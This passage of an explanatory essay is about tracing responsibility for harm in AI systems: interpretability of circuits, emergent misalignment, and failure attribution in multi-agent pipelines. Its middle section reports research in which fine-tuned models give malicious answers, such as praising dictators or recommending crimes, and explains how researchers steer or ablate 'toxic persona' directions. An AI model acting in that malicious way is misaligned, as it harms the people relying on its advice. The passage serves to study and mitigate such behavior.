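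Sutter and colleagues found such maps in practice, using the two-name task and an algorithm whose one internal variable records the order of the names. With a complicated map, this algorithm fitted language models of several sizes with 100 percent IIA before training, when their weights were still random. It also fitted models too small to learn the task. With linear maps, which correspond to directions in activation space, IIA in the largest model (410 million parameters) instead rose during training along with the model's performance.

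Restricting the map to directions avoids the trivial result, but it assumes that the model represents the variable as a direction. If the model represents the variable another way, the investigator may miss it. Sutter and colleagues know of no principled rule for deciding how complex a map to allow.

In one of their experiments, IIA was low when they tested the complicated map on sentences with names that were not in its training data. An investigator of the scoring model could likewise fit a map on some occupations and test it on others. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) recommends running the same analysis on copies of the network with random weights. If a method finds an age-discrimination algorithm in an untrained model, finding one in the real model is weak evidence that it is there. With 20 random copies, the lowest possible p-value is 1/21, just under the usual threshold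 of 0.05.

### Choosing between rival circuits

Finding several explanations that fit the existing evidence doesn't mean that no further evidence could separate them. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* gives a small example in which extra interventions do so. Translated to the scoring model, X is 1 if an applicant has a long career. Two components, A and B, each copy X, and the model rejects the applicant if either copy is 1. The table gives the outcome that each possible circuit predicts, with 1 for rejection:

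| | Short career | Long career | Short career, A set to 1 | Short career, B set to 1 |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Full model | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Circuit with A only | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Circuit with B only | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Circuit with A and B | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

On ordinary résumés, all three circuits (A alone, B alone, and both together) are perfectly faithful. Preferring the smallest makes the problem worse, because it leaves a tie between A and B and eliminates the only circuit that contains both. Setting each component to 1 on a résumé with a short career shows that the model uses both. Without this test, an investigator could blame one component when the two are redundant.

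If at least one candidate explanation is exactly right, testing more interventions can rule out rival explanations but never add new ones. In a large model, though, nobody knows in advance which interventions will tell the candidates apart, and backup pathways may operate only on certain inputs.

Rival circuits are sometimes versions of the same mechanism. Makou and colleagues used ACDC to extract 75 circuits from five language models for a simple copying task, in which the model continues a sequence that appeared earlier in the prompt. They tested groups of words that ranged from common to rare. The circuits looked different for common and rare words, but the edges specific to one group also helped with the others. In all but the smallest model, a core of edges shared by most of the groups recovered at least 99 percent of the circuits' performance.

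Makou and colleagues checked that their tests could detect a real difference by training small transformers to copy from the prompt after one cue and answer from memory after another. The tests correctly found separate mechanisms. An investigator can therefore run discovery several times, keep the edges that recur, and test each circuit on the inputs used to find the others. Makou and colleagues also recommend keeping only the circuit's edges during testing, because keeping every connection from the selected components, a common shortcut, raised accuracy by as much as 85 percentage points.

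Some alternatives are more than minor variations. In one demonstration, Goodfire removed 18 neurons from a language model, and the model's answer to a riddle about *The Lion King* changed from "Scar" to "Simba". *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?* (Yavuz, 2026) reports similar experiments on three smaller models, which tested how many of the neurons in such a group are necessary. The questions had two steps, such as naming the film's main character and then that character's enemy. For each question, Yavuz chose 12 neurons and replaced their activity with values from the first step alone, then tested all 4,096 possible subsets.

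Replacing all 12 neurons made the model prefer the first-step answer in 28 of 32 cases, while replacing 12 random neurons never did. In 17 of those 28 cases, at least two subsets with no neurons in common could each change the preference. This was more common when the model had been less confident of its original answer, but Yavuz chose the confidence cutoff after seeing some of the results.

If changing either of two separate groups inside the model changes the answer, both groups are but-for causes of the original answer. A report could correctly name one of them as a cause, but it would be wrong to call it *the* cause. These experiments also inserted information that favored the new answer, so they don't show that removing either group alone would also have changed the answer.

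How much the choice between circuits matters depends on what the circuit will be used for. Méloux and colleagues acknowledge that several explanations may be acceptable if all of them support the predictions and changes people need. An engineer who plans to weaken one head can use any circuit that correctly predicts the result. The choice may not affect liability either if every rival circuit lies inside a scoring model that one vendor built and trained. But if one circuit depended on the vendor's original training and another on the employer's later adjustments, different companies might be responsible.

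### From complete accounts to useful ones

Anthropic's *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025) applied attribution graphs to tasks such as planning rhymes, adding numbers and refusing harmful requests. The researchers said the graphs gave them satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and that even the successful cases captured only a small part of what the model was doing. At that success rate, an expert asked in court why a particular applicant was rejected would usually be unable to explain it.

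A partial account of a circuit can be enough to repair a model. In *Sparse Feature Circuits* (2024), Marks and colleagues studied a classifier that distinguished professors from nurses by their biographies. All the professors in its training data were men and all the nurses were women, so it had learned to rely on gender. The researchers found the features that most affected its answers, and a person removed those they judged to concern gender. The classifier then relied much less on gender. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026), which discusses this method, suggests also judging a circuit by whether knowing its connections helps researchers predict the effects of interventions better than descriptions of the features alone. In the biography experiment, much of the benefit could have come from the descriptions.

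Some researchers have adopted more practical goals. In *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, Neel Nanda describes how his team turned to problems in current models where they can measure whether interpretability helps. For the scoring model, researchers could check whether a proposed explanation helps an engineer reduce the age gap without making the scores less accurate.

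## A test case: broad misbehavior traced to one direction in a model

Researchers have come closest to tracing harm to a single internal component in work on emergent misalignment. Emergent misalignment occurs when a developer fine-tunes a model (trains it further on a smaller set of examples) to do one narrow bad thing, and the model also starts behaving badly on unrelated questions. Several teams have found directions in activation space that control this behavior, and have tested them in more ways than most proposed circuits have been tested.

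Jan Betley and colleagues discovered the effect in 2025. They fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 coding requests, each answered with code that contained an unmentioned security flaw. The model then gave some malicious answers to questions unrelated to code, including answers that praised dictators or recommended crimes. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (Nadaf, 2026) puts the rate at 20 percent of answers to eight selected questions and 6 percent of answers to 48 questions that Betley's team had registered in advance. *Transplanting, inverting, and preventing a misalignment persona* (Drake and Eberstadt, 2026) gives rates of about 50 percent for the newer GPT-4.1 and 4.7 percent for Qwen2.5-Coder-32B-Instruct, an open model. When Betley and colleagues presented the same kind of code as material for a security course, most of the effect disappeared, so flawed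 code alone can't explain it.

Other language models usually grade the answers in these experiments. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) cites evidence that changing the judge or the threshold substantially shifts the measured rate, even when the answers are identical. The rates below are therefore best compared within a study.

### How researchers found the direction

In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI reproduced the effect by training models on wrong advice about health, law, car maintenance and other subjects. A GPT-4o model trained on bad car advice suggested robbing a bank when someone asked it for quick ways to make money.

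To find the cause, the researchers used a sparse autoencoder with 2.1 million latents, trained on the middle layer of GPT-4o. They ran the original and fine-tuned models on 44 prompts and selected the 1,000 latents whose activity rose most after fine-tuning. They then steered the model with each latent by adding a multiple of its direction to the activations while the model wrote its answers, and kept the ten latents with the strongest effects. Adding any of these made the original GPT-4o misbehave, and subtracting it reduced misbehavior in the fine-tuned models. They called the strongest latent "toxic persona" because it was most active on quotations from morally questionable characters.

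Two other teams found directions by comparing averages. In *Convergent Linear Representations of Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Anna Soligo and colleagues extracted a direction from the activations of a fine-tuned Qwen model. Runjin Chen and colleagues' *Persona Vectors* (2025), from Anthropic, didn't require a misaligned model at all. As Moskvoretskii, Glandorf and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining*, describe the method, researchers prompt a model to show a trait, such as evil, and then to show its opposite. A judge discards answers that are incoherent or don't show the intended trait, and the researchers calculate:

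persona vector = average activation when showing the trait − average activation when showing its opposite

### Adding the direction and taking it away

A direction is sufficient for a behavior if adding it to a well-behaved model produces the behavior, and necessary if removing it from a misbehaving model stops the behavior. It is specific if adding or removing it changes little else.

Nadaf provides some of the clearest evidence that a few directions can be sufficient to cause misbehavior. Before any fine-tuning on bad advice, Nadaf extracted a small group of directions from Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct by having it process the same answers as if they were written first by a reckless speaker and then by a cautious one. Adding these directions in increasing amounts raised the share of misaligned answers from 0 to 0.3, 5.6, 19.8 and 45.4 percent, while at least 98 percent of answers stayed coherent.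 A random vector of the same size had no such effect. The largest amount produced more misaligned answers than fine-tuning on bad advice did (27.7 percent). To explain the fine-tuned model's answers, an investigator would also have to show that fine-tuning activated these directions strongly enough.

Whether a direction is sufficient to cause misaligned answers also depends on the model it is added to. Drake and Eberstadt took a direction from a misaligned model and added it to models that shared only their original training with the source. On average, 2.83 percent of answers were misaligned, compared with about 1.1 percent for random directions. In the standard instruction-trained model, the direction produced no misaligned answers in 800 attempts. A persona vector built by Chen and colleagues' method, added to the same model at the same strength, produced misaligned answers 11.5 percent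 of the time. In NESS terms, a direction is at most a necessary element of a sufficient set, with the rest of the model supplying the other elements.

Evidence that the direction is necessary for the misbehavior requires more care, because subtracting a direction differs from removing it. Wang and colleagues subtracted a fixed amount, which can push activity along the direction below its normal level. This can suppress misbehavior that the direction wasn't producing, just as a drug can lower a fever without acting on the infection.

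Ablation avoids this by setting the activity along the direction to zero. Soligo and colleagues reduced misbehavior this way in the fine-tuned model that their direction came from. Nadaf instead edited the weights of three fine-tuned models, subtracting the matching component from the changes that fine-tuning had made, but misbehavior did not fall. That component was only 0.3 percent of the total change.

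The timing of the removal matters too. When Nadaf removed the group of directions throughout fine-tuning, misaligned answers fell from 27.7 percent to zero. Removing the same number of random directions left the rate at 27.5 percent. But removing the original group from a model that had already been fine-tuned eliminated only about 36 percent of the misbehavior. These directions seem necessary for the misbehavior to develop, but account for only part of it afterward. The 36 percent figure is the relevant one for an investigator explaining harmful answers that a model has already given.

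Drake and Eberstadt also found that some misbehavior remained after ablation. In a model trained on bad medical advice, ablating the model's own direction reduced the misbehavior rate from 21.4 to 9.8 percent, while ablating a random direction left it near 22 percent. Ablating the persona vector built with Chen and colleagues' method did not reduce the rate at all, although adding that vector had produced misbehavior in all three models tested. A direction can therefore be enough to cause a behavior even if it isn't what caused that behavior in a particular model.

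### What else changes

Nadaf's intervention during training succeeded completely, but the model also stopped giving the bad advice that the fine-tuning was supposed to teach, and its score on that task fell from 0.902 to zero. Part of this drop was unavoidable because the same judge's alignment scores measured both outcomes, so any general improvement in behavior would have counted as failure on the narrow task. Still, we can't tell from the experiment whether the intervention removed a cause of broad misbehavior or removed the model's ability to play a bad character.

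In *BLOCK-EM*, Ustaomeroglu and Qu (2026) fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct with a penalty that applied whenever any of 20 latents moved further in the harmful direction than in the original model. Across six subjects, misaligned answers fell by an average of 93 percent, while performance on the narrow task fell by about 4 percent and incoherent answers rose by 2.7 percentage points. Penalizing random latents did not reduce misaligned answers comparably.

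A direction's name can be a poor guide to its effects. In *Safety Side Effects of Preventative Persona Steering*, Tang, Murillo and colleagues (2026) tested a technique in which a developer adds a persona vector during fine-tuning and removes it before use. The vector supplies the trait during training, so the weights need to change less to produce it. They used a vector for hallucination, the tendency to make things up. It cut the share of harmful test requests that one Qwen model carried out from 72.3 to 4.4 percent, but the model still hallucinated heavily. General knowledge scores hardly moved, so a developer who checked only those would have missed the change. Each result comes from a single run, and the vector may mostly have counteracted damage from the fine-tuning data, which had made the model much more likely to comply with harmful requests.

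### Whether it is the same direction every time

If ten latents can each produce misbehavior, it is hard to call one of them the cause. Wang and colleagues found that the ten had different effects. The toxic persona latent led the model to recommend illegal acts but not to make more factual errors, whereas a latent for sarcasm and satire did produce factual errors. Each fine-tuned model had its own mixture of faults, and no mixture matched the effects of any single latent.

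Training can also produce a substitute for a blocked direction. When Ustaomeroglu and Qu fine-tuned for more passes through the data, misbehavior gradually returned despite the penalty, even when they froze all the layers after the one they were monitoring. The misbehavior disappeared when they replaced that layer's activity at each generated word with the original model's, so the signal was still passing through the same layer. They searched the layer again and found other latents that could control the misbehavior. This resembles the backup heads in GPT-2, except that here the backup developed during this training. The original latents could still have been a cause of the misbehavior in the shorter run, but blocking them did not prevent it permanently.

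Whether a direction transfers between fine-tuned models seems to depend on how similar their training data are. Soligo and colleagues reported that directions from models trained on different subjects were highly similar, and that a direction from one could suppress misbehavior in others. Haseeb and Tahir (2026), in *Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?*, extended this to attention heads. They fine-tuned three copies of a small Qwen model on harmful medical advice, risky financial advice and dangerous sports recommendations. For each copy, they ranked the heads by how far they moved the original model toward misalignment, and three heads were in the top five every time. When they restored the original outputs of each copy's top five heads, the rate of misaligned answers fell from 41.7 to 11.1 percent in the sports copy, from 50.7 to 12.5 percent in the financial copy, and from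 38.9 to 22.9 percent in the medical copy. The test used only nine prompts, and a good deal of misbehavior remained.

But all three datasets consist of advice. In *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*, Li, Dai and colleagues (2026) compared them with insecure code. In an OLMo model, the medical and financial directions had an average similarity of 0.77, on a scale where 1 means identical and 0 unrelated. The medical and insecure-code directions had a similarity of −0.04. In the medical model, ablating its own direction reduced misaligned answers from 4.48 to 1.30 percent, but ablating the insecure-code model's direction raised them to 15.28 percent.

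An engineer who took a misalignment direction from one model and removed it from another could therefore make the harm worse. Sets of latents may transfer better, since Ustaomeroglu and Qu found their latents using bad financial advice and used them successfully on other subjects. But a court should want a test on the model that caused the harm.

*An Emergent Mirage* (Rao, Gong and colleagues, 2026) reports that internal signs of misalignment did not consistently follow a model's behavior. The researchers alternated between harmful and safe financial advice while training a Qwen model. During the first harmful phase, the direction of the weight changes turned abruptly, which earlier researchers had linked to the start of misbehavior. The turn did not recur in later phases.

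### The data, the training method or the original model

Even if a direction passed all these tests, we would still need to explain what made it active. Possible causes are the training data, the way the developer fine-tuned the model, and the original model.

The effect depends on the content of the data, since correct answers on the same subjects do not produce it. It also depends on the form. When Li and colleagues rewrote advice as code and code as advice while keeping the substance, misalignment fell by an average of 52.5 percent.

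The training method can matter just as much. Drake and Eberstadt compared full fine-tuning, which changes all of a model's weights, with LoRA, a cheaper method that leaves them fixed and trains a small set of additional ones. They used the same 32-billion-parameter Qwen model and the same data. The table gives the percentage of misaligned answers, and the last column applies the interaction formula from the example of 30 harmful outputs, with bad data and LoRA as the two components:

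| Training data | Good data, full | Good data, LoRA | Bad data, full | Bad data, LoRA | Interaction |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Code | 0.18 | 0.10 | 0.34 | 3.41 | +3.15 |
| Medical advice | 1.00 | 0.25 | 22.12 | 25.1 | +3.7 |

For code, neither the insecure code nor LoRA had much effect without the other, so almost the whole effect is an interaction, as in the joint case of that example. For medical advice, the bad data caused most of the harm under both methods, so it is reasonable to attribute the harm to the data. The medical figures come from one training run per cell, while the code figures combine four. In one of those four runs, LoRA produced almost no misbehavior, so chance in training also affects the results.

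The model as it was before fine-tuning also contributes to the misbehavior. Moskvoretskii and colleagues extracted persona vectors, including one for evil, from OLMo-3-7B as early as 0.22 percent of the way through its initial training, and those vectors still steered the finished model. Nadaf's directions also existed before the harmful fine-tuning, but Nadaf took them from a model that had already learned to follow instructions, so they may not date from the initial training. Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026), in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, found that a model's activations on a question before fine-tuning could predict how well aligned its answer would be afterward.

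Wang and colleagues suggest that a model learns to represent many kinds of character, including malicious ones, during its initial training. On their account, fine-tuning on bad answers strengthens the malicious characters because they make those answers more likely, and the model then behaves like them in other contexts. Li and colleagues doubt that the model adopts a general evil character. In their experiments, misbehavior was worst on questions that the original model represented as similar to the training data, with an average rank correlation of −0.73 between distance from that data and harm. Models that were only told to be evil showed no consistent pattern. Under either account, the direction links the training to the harmful answer, but finding the direction doesn't establish what activated it.

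Reversing the misbehavior with further training doesn't establish whether one direction is responsible either. Wang and colleagues largely removed the misbehavior from a model trained on insecure code by training it on a small amount of correct health advice, unrelated to the original fault. Rao and colleagues also saw rapid recovery at first, but it largely disappeared when they made the safe answers as short as the harmful ones.

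### From the direction to the responsible party

Suppose a vendor builds the hiring system's assistant by fine-tuning another company's model on the employer's old interview notes, some of which give invented reasons for rejecting people. The assistant begins to mislead recruiters about unrelated matters, and an engineer proves that one direction in the model is responsible. The proof may be correct without showing whether the employer, the vendor or the model's developer was at fault, because the same direction might be active if the employer kept dishonest records, the vendor chose an unsuitable training method, or an outsider planted bad examples in the notes.

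Both can be causes, since the false notes could be a but-for cause of the direction's activity, which could be a but-for cause of the misleading answers. To test the notes, the vendor would have to fine-tune the original model again, preferably several times, with honest notes and everything else unchanged. To test the training method, it would keep the notes and change the method. If the results looked like the code row of the table, each company could truthfully say that its contribution was harmless without the other's.

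Testing the original model's part is harder, because nobody can easily rebuild the model without the direction. Such a model might also be worse at legitimate work. When Nadaf prevented fine-tuning from changing a related set of weights, the model became largely unable to portray a convincing bad character on request, which a novelist might want. If most capable models have such directions, then under Halpern and Hitchcock's approach the developer did nothing abnormal by supplying a model with one, while the false notes are abnormal because an employer should keep accurate notes.

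Internal evidence can still help show what a company could have known. In Wang and colleagues' experiments, the toxic persona latent became noticeably more active when only 5 percent of the training examples were bad, although the models still gave no misaligned answers on the usual tests. Misaligned answers appeared only once bad examples made up 25 percent of the health data or 75 percent of the code. A vendor able to monitor the latent would have had a warning before releasing the assistant that an employer who saw only its answers would have lacked.

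## Finding the failing part in pipelines and teams of agents

Someone who cannot look inside a model can still replace one stage of the pipeline, but the result may not show which stage was at fault. *On Human Intellect and Machine Failures* (2016) examined an image-captioning system and found that fixing one component could leave the captions no better or even make them worse.

The captioning system had three components. A visual detector listed and scored words for what it recognized in the image. A language model, which had no access to the image, turned those words into captions and passed on the 500 most likely. A reranker then chose the caption that best matched the image. Correcting the detector so that it lists an unusual object would improve the caption only if the language model could fit the new word into a likely sentence and the reranker picked that sentence. A correct but unexpected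 word could also lead the language model to write something stranger than before. So a repair that fails to improve the caption doesn't show that the detector was working well, because a weakness in the next component may have hidden the benefit.

### Fair parts and an unfair whole

Harm can also arise when every component passes its own test. Dwork and Ilvento (2018), in *Fairness Under Composition*, showed that classifiers that are fair in isolation do not necessarily form a fair system. To see how, suppose that 100 older and 100 younger people apply to the employer, and that the recruiter interviews only those whom neither the scoring model nor the assistant rejects. The numbers are invented:

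| Applicants | Scoring model rejects | Assistant rejects | Both reject | At least one rejects |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 100 younger | 40 | 40 | 40 | 40 |
| 100 older | 40 | 40 | 0 | 80 |

Each component rejects 40 percent of both groups. The two components reject the same younger applicants but different older ones, perhaps because the scoring model marks down long careers and the assistant marks down career breaks. The system as a whole therefore rejects older applicants at twice the rate of younger ones.

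Replacing either component with one that rejects nobody would close the gap, so each is a but-for cause of all 40 extra rejections. The gap is 0 with either component alone and 40 with both, so it comes entirely from their interaction. An auditor can find that interaction only by comparing the two components' decisions on the same people. If each component's vendor has only its own results, both vendors could honestly report that their product treats the groups equally.

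Dwork and Ilvento were mainly concerned with individual fairness, which requires a system to treat similar people similarly, but they extended their results to many measures that compare groups. They also showed that someone can build a fair system from components that look unfair, for example by using one to offset another. (In *Connecticut v. Teal*, the U.S. Supreme Court considered whether a fair overall result excuses an unfair step.)

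The same problem arises with safety. In *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems*, a report for the Australian government, Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2026) warn that agents may fail together even if each passes its own safety evaluation. An agent here is a language model that plans, acts through software tools, observes the result and repeats. In one of their examples, a worker asks a company chatbot for a flight to a conference without mentioning a departure airport or cabin class. The chatbot passes on the request accurately. The booking agent assumes that the traveler is an executive leaving from head office, which is usually correct, and books a business-class seat from the wrong airport.

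A form with a required field for the airport would have prevented the mistake, so the best place to make the repair is the handoff between the two agents. An investigator might not list that handoff as a component. Reid and colleagues recommend testing the assembled system, including by deliberately inserting faults at its handoffs.

### Naming the agent that failed

A team of agents can produce a log of more than a hundred steps. Engineers often give such a log to another language model, known as a judge, and ask it to name the agent at fault. *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?* (2025) introduced a benchmark, Who&When, to measure how well this works. It contains 184 logs of failed tasks from 127 systems, and human annotators labeled each with the responsible agent and the step where it went wrong. The best early judges named the right agent in 53.5 percent of cases and the right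 step in 14.2 percent.

The labels use a version of the but-for test. *From Flat Logs to Causal Graphs* (Wang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) defines an error as decisive if correcting it would have turned the failure into a success. If a log contains several decisive errors, the earliest counts as the root cause. This rule makes scoring possible by giving every log a single correct answer, but it excludes any later but-for causes.

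Wang and colleagues compared their own method, CHIEF, with eight others. The table shows the percentage of correct answers for four of the methods when each was also given the correct answer to the original task. Ma, Zhu and colleagues (2025) report in *Automatic Failure Attribution and Critical Step Prediction Method for Multi-Agent Systems* that the logs are 5 to 10 steps long for the computer-generated systems and 5 to 130 for the hand-crafted ones.

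| Method | Agent, hand-crafted | Step, hand-crafted | Agent, generated | Step, generated |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Random guess | 12.0 | 4.2 | 29.1 | 19.1 |
| Judge that reads the whole log at once | 50.0 | 5.2 | 61.1 | 13.5 |
| FAMAS, which replays the task many times | 62.1 | 41.4 | 55.6 | 23.8 |
| CHIEF | 77.6 | 29.3 | 76.8 | 52.0 |

The newer methods are much better than the early judges, but even CHIEF misses the right step about half the time on short logs and about 70 percent of the time on the hand-crafted ones. When CHIEF isn't given the correct answer to the task, which an investigator may not have, its accuracy in naming the agent falls to 72.4 percent on the short logs and 68.8 percent on the hand-crafted ones. The simple judge found the right step in the generated logs less often than a random guess.

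Identifying the agent that failed is easier than identifying the step, because a log contains fewer agents than steps. *Can Failed Trajectories Reveal Where Agents Go Wrong?* (2026) reports an average of 5.7 agents per hand-crafted log and 3.6 per generated one. A judge based on GPT-4o named the right agent in 59.8 percent of the hand-crafted logs but the right step in only 6.9 percent, so it often named the right agent but the wrong step. In those cases, an engineer would know which agent to examine but not what to change. In a lawsuit, the model's answer could identify the right company but cite conduct that did no harm.

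*DeFA* (2026) reports that judges that read the logs step by step found the exact step with the mistake in 22 to 27 percent of all 184 cases, and came within three steps in 59 to 61 percent. But three steps either way covers up to seven steps, which is most or all of a short log. *Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution* (2026) points out that if the labeled mistakes tend to occur at similar points in the logs, a method can score well by learning those positions without identifying what went wrong. The paper therefore reports each method's improvement over a guess based on position alone.

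A larger successor, Who&When Pro, contains 12,326 runs in which researchers deliberately inserted an error, according to *CatchBench* (2026). *CoEvo-RSI* (2026) used this benchmark without its single-agent runs because existing methods already solve nearly all of them. Much of the remaining difficulty therefore seems to come from having several agents.

Methods and labels may sometimes disagree without either being wrong. *Rethinking Failure Attribution in Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) argues that a failed run can have several reasonable attributions, because there is often more than one correct way to do a task. In the hiring system, one expert might blame the parser for misreading "1989–present", while another might blame the assistant for not noticing that the date conflicted with the rest of the résumé. A score on Who&When measures how often a method agrees with the annotators' choice.

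### Why the first error may not be the cause

As the misread date showed, a failure may become visible only after it reaches a later component. Ma and colleagues describe a web search in which the last agent reports that it found nothing. Existing methods often attribute the failure to that agent, although an earlier one wrote a search query that was too narrow. *Beyond Individual Intelligence* (2026), a survey of the field, adds that most methods assume a single cause, which doesn't fit failures that have several causes or spread from one agent to others.

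Blaming the earliest known error is not reliable either. A later agent may have corrected it, or an earlier component may have made a mistake that no check detected. In one log that Wang and colleagues examined, a coordinating agent noted at step 14 that a place had to be within a five-minute walk. The web-search agent overlooked this requirement at step 16, and the failure appeared at step 19. Wang and colleagues consider it unclear whether the coordinating agent or the web-search agent was responsible.

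An investigator can still reasonably start with the earliest known error, as long as the investigation doesn't stop there. Reid and colleagues cite a study of a pipeline with a planner, an agent that carried out the plan, and a critic. A flawed plan at the first step was the best single predictor of failure, and the later agents corrected only a small fraction of earlier errors.

*SETA* tries to avoid relying on order by collecting statistics from many runs. An engineer alters an input in a way that should make no important difference, such as adding artificial fog to a photograph, and checks whether each component's output stays within set limits. For the hiring system, the engineer might change the layout of a résumé without changing its content. The method then calculates a score for each component:

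failure contribution = system failures in which the component fails its check ÷ all system failures

This score's weakness is that the method counts the system as failing whenever any component fails its own check. Every component failure is therefore a system failure. Since the denominator is also the same for every component, the score ranks components only by how often they fail.

Suppose changing the layout makes the parser misread the dates on 20 résumés, and the scoring model fails its check on the same 20 because it received false dates. The scoring model also fails on another 10 résumés through a fault of its own. The parser fails in 20 of the 30 system failures, so its score is 0.67. The scoring model fails in all 30, so its score is 1. The scores show which component's output is least stable, but an engineer who used them to decide what to repair first would choose the scoring model.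 Repairing its own fault would prevent only 10 failures, while repairing the parser would prevent 20.

CHIEF instead tries to reconstruct how errors passed between agents. To build a causal graph, a language model divides the log into subtasks, records what each agent observed, thought, did and obtained, and links each step to the earlier steps whose output it used. Because there are no reference answers for the intermediate steps, the model also writes a standard for each subtask, stating the subtask's goal and what would count as success.

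CHIEF then works backward from the end of the log, looking for subtasks that missed their standard, then for the agents and steps that went wrong within them. If a suspect step turned correct input into a bad result, the error began there. If its input was already wrong, CHIEF follows the links back to the step that first corrupted the information. When two agents are stuck in a loop, it attributes the failure to the coordinator if the coordinator keeps repeating a failed instruction, and to the other agent if the coordinator has tried sensible alternatives. It ignores errors that a later step corrected.

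This procedure would probably trace the misread date to the parser if the log included the original résumé. But CHIEF never reruns the system. Its links and its conclusions about what would have happened are a language model's judgments about the log, and Wang and colleagues acknowledge that an imagined link can lead to a wrong diagnosis. FAMAS, which does rerun the task, found the right step more often in the hand-crafted logs but used about eight times as many tokens.

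Ma and colleagues combine a causal graph with Shapley values. They multiply each agent's Shapley value by the estimated improvement in the outcome if that agent had performed normally. The estimate helps because a Shapley value alone can't predict the effect of a repair, as the earlier example of 30 harmful outputs showed. Their method found the right step in up to 36.2 percent of cases. Changes based on its findings raised task success by an average of 22.4 percent, so an attribution can evidently help with repair even when it is often wrong about the exact step.

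### Signed records, replay and degrees of responsibility

All these methods assume the log is accurate. Once several companies face liability, each has a reason to dispute the log or change it. *AUDITA* has each component sign every message it sends, list the earlier messages it acted on, and state the effect the message should have. The system regularly seals the record with a cryptographic code so anyone can detect later changes or deletions.

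After a harmful event, the tool first applies a "production gate", which removes any message whose effect never contributed to the harm. Suppose a planner orders a warehouse robot to drive too fast, a supervisor cancels the order before the robot acts, and a later order from another agent causes a collision. The canceled order gets a responsibility degree of 0, although the planner may have breached a duty by giving it.

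The gate needs information that an ordinary transcript may not contain. In one test, two incidents had identical transcripts, each with two dangerous commands. In the first incident, both commands took effect and were redundant causes. In the second, a lock had blocked the second command, so there was only one cause. A judge that read only the transcripts had to give the same answer for both incidents.

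The tool grades the remaining messages using the modified Halpern–Pearl definition and Chockler and Halpern's degree of responsibility. It then replays the incident with the proposed cause changed, and reports the cause only if the risk of harm falls by at least a preset amount. So when a replay is inconclusive, the tool tends to miss a cause rather than name the wrong component. The final report gives separate findings on duty, breach, causation and harm for each component or person.

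The guarantees depend on three assumptions, and the hiring system would have trouble meeting at least two of them. First, someone must be able to rerun every component exactly, with the same weights, software and random choices. If an outside company hosts the assistant, the employer may have to rely on a statistical estimate from repeated runs. Nobody can rerun the recruiter. Second, all influence between components must pass through the record, so a hiring manager's remark to the recruiter over lunch would violate this assumption. When researchers moved 31 percent of the coordination in simulated incidents outside the record, the tool missed 0.157 of the responsibility but assigned none wrongly. Third, the keys that components use to sign their messages must not be stolen.

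*AUDITA* compares its results with those of other methods on the mathematics pipeline described earlier, where one component combined the answers of three solvers. The error is the total difference between the degrees of responsibility a method reports and those in the answer key:

| Method | Error |
|---|---:|
| Language-model judge | 0.589 |
| Single-site scoring, which changes one component at a time | 0.408 |
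| Shapley values | 0.223 |
| AUDITA, with the correct answers to the problems | 0.170 |
| AUDITA, without them | 0.159 |

The answer key takes duties into account and otherwise uses the same theory of responsibility as the tool, so a judge that names one culprit loses points whenever the theory finds two. The low error is good evidence that the tool applies its theory correctly to these incidents, but it can't show that a court or an engineer should prefer that theory. The ranking also depends on the pipeline's model. With the smallest of three models, Shapley values had a lower error (0.041) than the tool (0.111).

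Other results depend less on how one measures responsibility. When researchers simulated 300 accidents that no component had caused, the tool never blamed a component, but the judges always did, even though their instructions allowed them to answer "none". A judge's decision to blame a component is therefore weak evidence that the component was responsible.

The tool's advantage also disappears when it can't rerun anything. On the fixed logs of Who&When, a reduced version named the right agent in 40.8 percent of cases, compared with 41.3 to 51.1 percent for judges using the same language model.

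### One inserted fault, two causes

The most important result for attribution came from incidents in which the researchers had inserted a single fault. They expected very few of these to have joint causes. Instead, 56 of 57 harmful incidents in one set, 43 of 47 in another and 39 of 41 in a third had two causes, a solver and the combining component. (These are 98, 91 and 95 percent, although *AUDITA* gives the range as 95 to 98.)

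The design of the pipeline helps explain this. The combining component was supposed to merge the solvers' answers by a fixed rule. If the rule was something like a majority vote, one wrong solver out of three could not produce a wrong final answer unless the combining component also broke the rule. A benchmark that labeled only the inserted fault would then omit a but-for cause in almost every case. This is a concern for Who&When Pro, whose labels also depend on inserted errors.

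The number of causes an investigator finds depends on the duties assigned to the components. The combining component counts as a cause because its behavior is compared with that of a version that did its duty. If its only duty were to pass on the first answer it received, the solver might be the only component at fault. When researchers kept the causal facts of their incidents the same and changed only the standard of duty, the finding of who was culpable changed in 69.8 percent of the incidents. An employer and its vendors could therefore agree on how a rejection came about and still disagree about who was responsible.

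The researchers also looked for neglected duties in Who&When. In 58.7 percent of its logs, an agent whose role was to verify or coordinate stayed silent during the decisive error, and the annotators blamed a different agent. Silence doesn't prove that the agent could have noticed the error, so this figure is better evidence of how often annotators had to choose between agents than of how often they chose wrongly.

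Separating causation from breach also avoids blaming components that someone else has drawn into the harm. For example, an agent could have a rule to act dangerously whenever it receives a message from a particular colleague. The colleague's message would then be a but-for cause of the harm, although the message itself is harmless. In 600 simulated incidents of this kind, the tool gave the colleague a degree of responsibility of 1 but never found it culpable, because it had breached no duty.

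These experiments were simulations, some based on 42 public records of robot accidents. None of those accidents had redundant causes. Whenever several things went wrong, such as a missing guard and a worker in the wrong place, the accident required all of them. If AI pipelines resemble industrial robots in this respect, an investigator will more often find several but-for causes than none. Language models may behave differently because they have backup heads.

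### When no step was decisive

Reid and colleagues distinguish three reasons why an investigator may fail to find the agent that caused a harm:

- The records are missing or scattered among several agents.
- The records are complete, but the decisive step is hard to identify.
- Causation is diffuse, meaning that no decisive step exists because the harm came from many individually reasonable actions.

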